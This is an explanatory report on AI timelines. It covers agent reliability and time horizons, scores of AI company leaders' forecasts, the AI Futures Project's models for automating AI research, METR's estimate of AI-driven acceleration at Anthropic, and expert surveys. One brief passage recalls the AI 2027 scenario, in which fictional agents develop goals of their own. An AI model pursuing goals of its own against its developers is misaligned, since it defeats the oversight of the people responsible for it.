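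But this calculation assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success, and GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. On such a task, each attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong result. If it misses one error in ten, there is a 41% chance that it will do so within five attempts. The agent therefore has to give up at some point and ask a person for help. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had worsened in some of the newest models.

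Checks also matter when agents divide up a long job, which helps only if someone can check the parts separately. Under the declining-hazard formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task in one go. Splitting the task into ten four-hour parts lowers the chance to 17%, because every part begins with the riskiest stretch. If a perfect checker examines each part and allows one independent retry, the chance rises to 77%.

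Many tasks also need few nines of reliability. According to METR's January list of limitations, some work requires at least 98% reliability, but only where reliability is critical and results are hard to check.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be judged against human reliability at each task length, since people also fail at long tasks. It measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, which suggests that models will match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. The comparison with people is sensible, but the date is fragile because the reliability curves for models and people are nearly parallel, so a small improvement in a model greatly changes where they cross. METR's testers also often failed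 for reasons unrelated to the task, so the human standard is probably too low.

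## What have AI companies said agents would do by a given date, and did they?

Leaders of AI companies usually make their forecasts in interviews or essays, where they talk about agents joining the workforce or writing most code. They rarely state these forecasts as time horizons or nines of reliability, so anyone who scores them has to decide what would count as a forecast coming true.

| Date | Statement | Test | Result by December 2026 |
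|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Agents do a large part of the daily work at several big companies by the end of 2025 | Late, though "may" makes it impossible to call false |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | AI writes 90% of the lines added to shared programs by September 10, 2025 | False for code in general, late inside Anthropic |
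| March 2025 | Amodei: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | None | Too vague to score |
| March 2025 | Amodei: in two to four years, models match Nobel winners and can do any remote work | The same wording, by March 2029 | Open |
| October 2025 | Altman: AI may make small discoveries in 2026 | Experts accept a new result that AI found | Happened, on a far larger scale |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's definition | Met, with OpenAI as the judge |
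| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None agreed | Open |
| Early 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft: AI automates all white-collar work in 18 months | The same wording | Open until about mid-2027 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: AGI in two to three years | None agreed | Open until late 2029 |

### Agents in the workforce

Altman's January forecast in *Reflections* does not specify an occupation, a company or an amount of change. In a later essay, he described an agent much more precisely, as a junior software engineer who handles tasks up to a couple of days long with a lot of supervision, but he gave no date.

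Even OpenAI's research division would have failed the table's test for the January forecast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents' combined running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. On a looser reading, the forecast could be counted as correct, because "the first AI agents" might mean only a handful, and Anthropic's staff were already giving Claude Code hard tasks in 2025.

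Programmers elsewhere noticed the change at about the same time. Willison felt that the models of November 2025 could suddenly solve much harder coding problems, and the following September he called 2026 the year this way of working took off. For software, Altman was roughly six months to a year too early. Other work has changed less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and sees no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026.

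### Ninety percent of which code?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on March 10, 2025. He said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months. He expected that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how it fits with other code, and whether its design is secure.

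News reports made Amodei's forecast sound both more and less ambitious than it was. Fortune (2025) quoted his "may" in its article but dropped it from a photo caption, which said AI would be writing all code within a year. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline for 90% of code as six to nine months, three months longer than he had forecast.

Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on whose code he meant and what counts as code, and he specified neither. The first three rows below come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the forecast, and the last comes from Fortune's 2026 article. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to a shared program that other people use.

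| What counts | AI's share | Was it 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams, fall 2025 | About 90% | Yes |
| All merged code at Anthropic, fall 2025 | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once, fall 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| Code at most other businesses, January 2026 | 20–40% | No |

The same company can arrive at both 50% and 90%, depending on which code it counts. Suppose its people and agents merge 1,000 lines a day, half of them written by AI, and the agents also write 4,000 lines of scripts that run once and are then discarded. AI has written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines).

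Merged code is the better measure, because agents can produce throwaway scripts very easily and people rarely mean such scripts when they discuss a programmer's output. By that measure, Amodei's forecast failed even inside Anthropic. Redwood Research reads his wording as implying a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

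Amodei judged his own forecast more favorably. In September 2025 he put AI's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". He later told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked if that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more careful, and says that AI writes most of the code "at major AI companies".

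The forecast probably came true inside Anthropic by September 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes company figures of about 2,500 merged code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. Even if people had made every change in May and kept up that pace, agents would have made about 92% of the changes in September. This estimate counts changes rather than lines of code, and it assumes that people didn't become much faster.

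By early 2026 Amodei was calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he set out a series of harder ones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's present tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
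4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, already write all the code that computers run. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of supervision, since a person may still review every line. Amodei's newer forecast is more relevant because it is about AI handling coding from start to finish, which he expects within one or two years, or by early 2028 at the latest.

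His broadest forecast from March 2025 will also be easier to grade than the one about code, because he said he was 70 or 80% confident in it. Its Brier score will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if models can do any remote work by March 2029, and between 0.49 and 0.64 if they can't.

### OpenAI's research intern

On October 28, 2025, Altman said in a livestream that OpenAI was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these internal goals and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them.

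OpenAI at first described the intern only loosely, as a system that would speed up researchers' work significantly by using massive amounts of computing, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more specific in a spring 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern could try out a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system in 2026 to carry out an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment" successfully.

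On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

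OpenAI's definition is close to what Pachocki had described in the spring, so the company doesn't seem to have made the goal easier at the last moment. But the definition includes no success rate. An agent that completed one in ten of the multi-day tasks, with a person correcting it along the way, would arguably meet it.

Most of the evidence showed how much researchers used agents. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

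A better sign came from OpenAI's internal help desks, where researchers posted fewer requests for technical help. One team stopped holding help sessions entirely. Researchers could still have asked a colleague, so the agents' answers were presumably good enough. But fixing a broken experiment is not a research task of several days, and OpenAI's success figures covered much shorter work, often done with human help.

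METR's later estimate of a work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra gives OpenAI more support, and interns do need direction, so I would count the goal as met. If the test were unsupervised work, such as completing half of all day-long research tasks with no intervention, I would count it as missed. OpenAI's October success rate of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks was well short of that.

### The automated researcher

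OpenAI's description of its 2028 goal has changed. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. In September 2026 OpenAI described an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". This may mean only that people will watch the system for safety, or it may mean that the system will still need their help. In the second case, OpenAI could declare success in March 2028 while people continue to check every result.

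Choosing what to work on is probably the hardest part. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what its coding agents write is high-level planning. Pachocki thinks larger projects still need a person with an overall vision who can see which pieces fit together.

A convincing test would need outside judges, and OpenAI would have to publish the rule for passing in advance. For example, OpenAI could give the system 20 one-sentence research goals and leave it to work alone for three months. Outside researchers would then compare its results with those of human teams, without knowing which were which.

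OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company announced its intern, Pachocki was calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after a security incident. A deliberate delay would make the forecast wrong without showing that the technology had fallen short.

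### Motives and bias

Early dates can help a company raise money. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* notes that OpenAI announced its roadmap on the day it completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise capital. OpenAI says the new structure makes it easier to raise the "vast sums" it needs for computing. Early dates may also attract researchers, though this is harder to document.

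But OpenAI was also betting heavily on its own forecasts. That week, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion and said he was comfortable with them because of the growth he expected in capabilities and revenue. Committing that much would be reckless if he privately expected slow progress.

Leaders also see models before the public does, which should help most with short-term forecasts about their own companies. Amodei's forecast about code, read charitably, was a short-term forecast about Anthropic, and it still failed. He also overstated the share of Anthropic's code that AI was already writing, which he could have looked up. Redwood Research therefore gives his offhand remarks little weight and trusts specific claims in Anthropic's formal reports on its models more.

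Leaders have also been too cautious. In October 2025 Altman expected that AI might make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than 11 months later. Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 at the earliest. According to AI Forecast Ledger, by October 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029.

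Suleyman's forecast is much bolder, but the wording in the table comes from a Fortune headline that appeared beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). The headline may be more definite than what Suleyman said, as Fortune's caption about Amodei was more definite than what Amodei said.

So far, AI company leaders have mostly predicted widespread use of agents too early, while their forecasts of what the best models could do have mostly been about right or too cautious. Amodei told Patel that use lags because big companies adopt a new tool many months after individual programmers do, since their lawyers have to approve it and someone has to set it up for the whole staff. Patel suspects that people use slow adoption as an excuse when a model isn't good enough. Too few forecasts have resolved to be confident of the pattern, and some of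 them are well known only because they were bold.

AI leaders have been much less overoptimistic than Musk has been about driverless cars. Todd finds that developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18. In September 2026, OpenAI had 18 months left to meet its target for an automated researcher. If that took one to three times as long, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This range is rough because Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

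## How do the AI 2027 authors get from agent benchmarks to dates for automated research?

OpenAI has set a target of building an automated researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a model that anyone can run online to forecast when similar milestones will arrive. In November 2026, its forecasters all concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

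### The scenario

The group is best known for a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, followed a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its agents improved:

- Mid-2025: agents are clumsy personal assistants that can order a burrito but ask the user to confirm the purchase. Specialized coding agents start to save programmers hours or even days.
- Early 2026: agents begin to automate coding.
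- By mid-2027: Agent-2 and Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research and development, and progress becomes ten times as fast.
- Later in 2027: OpenBrain creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Superintelligence, or AI much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task, follows by the end of the year.

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as the authors' best guess for the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", although the group's model gave December 2028. He distrusted the model and added time for mistakes he couldn't identify.

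The details of the story are even less likely. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs develop. Even a story with only five independent details, each 80% likely, would be right on all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### What the milestones mean

The group's forecasts now center on two milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

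Neither milestone requires unsupervised work. Suppose a company's engineers produce one unit of software a day without AI, AI produces five without the engineers, and together they produce eight. The company has an Automated Coder, because the AI alone produces more than the engineers alone. But the company would produce three fewer units a day without its engineers, so it would keep them, perhaps to review the AI's code. The definitions are also hard to use as resolution criteria, since no company will face either choice in practice.

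### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the scenario. It put full coding automation about three to five years later, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The calculation has four steps:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon, at 80% success, that an Automated Coder would need.
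2. The model converts this horizon into "effective compute", which is the computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gives the same result with half the computing doubles effective compute.
3. The model projects how fast effective compute will grow, given trends in computing and in the number of human researchers.
4. The model feeds the AI's own work back into the projection. Better AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Training methods then improve faster, which brings the next AI sooner.

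Each forecaster enters a range of values for the uncertain quantities, so the result is a range of dates.

The choice of horizon is largely guesswork. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A simplified calculation, without the feedback in step 4, shows how much the forecast date depends on this choice and on the shape of the trend. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes four months. Reaching a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, takes 10.7 doublings.

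| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 5% less time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | June 2028 | February 2028 | November 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | September 2029 | December 2028 | May 2028 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | March 2030 | March 2029 | July 2028 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, instead of the same time, a one-year requirement is met 16 months sooner. Raising the requirement to three years adds six months if the doubling time is constant, but only two if it shrinks.

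The first big revision came in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's newer task suite, added results for new models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo's from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

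The change in doubling time is supported by data and affects the date more than the lower requirement does. With a constant doubling time and a three-year requirement, it brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by another six. But a constant four-month doubling time would still put a one-year horizon in September 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median seems to rely on progress speeding up.

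### Extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding

In August 2026 the group added a method that it now prefers. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

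D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These values give a wait of 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months, until May 2028. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Value changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
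| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | May 2030 |

This method is less sensitive to the endpoint than the horizon method, but much more sensitive to today's value, which nobody has measured well. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. A METR study of software developers put the value between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

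The doubling time also relies on self-reports by staff. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

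He was right to be cautious, because the surveys aren't comparable. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. In May, METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of judging one's own speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

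A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is fairly weak support, because the same few people chose the uncertain values for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen some results from the uplift method before he set its values.

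### How the scenario has fared

The scenario includes many numbers that its authors can compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the group gave a range of 70–90% in August.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
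| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A central run of the original model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Substantial by the end of 2025 | Well behind |

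The grade for AI 2027's time horizon forecast depends on which prediction is used. The graph originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve than the model produced. The horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph. Using the model's actual output is a fairer test of the model, but readers in April 2025 saw the steeper curve, so a grade of what they were told should use the graph.

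The authors judge most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, agents struggled to win users as personal assistants, while coding agents caught on quickly. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, as far as the authors knew, and American companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. But the scenario was about right on the gap between the leading American and Chinese models, which was roughly half a year.

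The website Second Thoughts objects that the overall grade of 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction, and that the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue has since passed the scenario's figure. Revenue is good evidence that agents are useful, but the date of automated research depends more on the research speed-up. Part of the shortfall in that speed-up arose because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025.

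Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace of progress found in the grading gives revised dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 12 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after about 50, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

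### METR's visit to Anthropic

The group's largest revision came in November 2026, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

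The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, according to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary. That is a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

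METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level (80% of the total increase of 0.9 is 0.72). That research speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in February it had been far behind.

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a far larger speed-up of researchers' work. Progress also comes from training compute, which grows at its own rate, so training methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays fixed, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten, because good ideas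 get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the group's August forecast. Kokotajlo relied then partly on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was multiplying research labor by 1.7. For that multiplier to reach 10 in three months, the gain over unassisted labor (the multiplier minus 1) would have to double about 3.7 times, each time in less than a month. More likely, the August estimate was too low, the November one is too high, or both. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

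### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
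| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

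In August, every forecaster's version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November below 4%. If the acceleration is real, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. The group admits that the model was wrong and hasn't worked out why. The February 2027 date is therefore the least trustworthy in the table, because it comes from the few runs that happened to match METR's estimate. If progress sped up for a different reason than in those runs, they are weak evidence about 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

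The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be.

### Is the acceleration real, and is AI causing it?

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including the reasons for crediting AI with the current acceleration, so outsiders can't check the most important step. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Still, the company doesn't seem to dispute the general picture. According to Cotra, Anthropic's stock-market filing warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress due to AI. A company selling shares might want to appear to be making fast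 progress, but crossing this threshold also invites more scrutiny.

The public data are also consistent with a less dramatic explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the pseudonymous blogger still updates, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's public models show no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time gain a year later. If so, there is no reason to expect further acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models,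 followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

Computing for experiments could be another cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if computing for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as much if it doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If so, automated research could still arrive early, but the pace would depend more on how many chips a company can get.

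The best comparison with another company is Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

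A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because AI's help may only have kept progress from slowing as ideas got harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures.

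The AI Futures forecast requires only one company to automate its research, so Google's steady trend doesn't refute it. But Google's agents already write most of its code, so the trend is evidence that automating coding doesn't by itself double the pace of research. For agents to be doubling Anthropic's pace, they would have to be much better than Google's or be doing something besides coding, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

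## What do expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets expect?

The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for automated research comes from a small team of forecasters. Larger groups expect comparable milestones later, with AI researchers and forecasting panels mostly choosing the late 2040s or the 2050s and prediction market traders choosing the 2030s. But most of these groups underestimated AI progress on questions that have since been resolved.

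### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 authors, paid those who took part, and received 2,778 responses, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 15% response rate may have biased the results, but it probably had little effect on the forecast dates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected advanced AI earlier, so a more representative sample would have given slightly earlier dates.

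AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has two main questions about timing. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers.

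| Machines can do | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two answers contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that automating all labor also requires companies to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. More likely, respondents pictured a test question when they read "task" and a surgeon or a plumber when they read "occupation". This is a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer. Here the difference is 69 years, which is more than either answer moved between the two surveys.

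The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's points and then merge the curves, and that both steps take judgment. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40% and the median is 20%, so the two methods can produce different dates for the group.

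The latest round took place in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd reports that the survey's median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

Publishing AI research doesn't require skill at forecasting, and respondents spend only about 15 minutes on the whole survey. AI Impacts recommends treating the dates they give as rough estimates. The surveys are better evidence of how much researchers disagree and which way their opinions are moving.

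### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month for three years. This shows who changes their mind and, eventually, whose forecasts are worth following. Its experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

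LEAP's definition of AGI roughly describes an AI that could do any office job. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

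Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the typical expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the typical expert gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizons at 80% success. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
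| Year the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The first forecast was nearly obsolete before the survey closed. On May 8, three days before the deadline, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The second forecast may soon be obsolete too. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and if the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon is already about seven hours. At the November rate of progress, the longest 80% horizon would pass eight hours by early 2027, about three years before the experts' median forecast.

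Coding forecasts were no more accurate. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved only five of 15 problems, two more than earlier models had solved between them. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, but the test's small size does not explain an error of five years.

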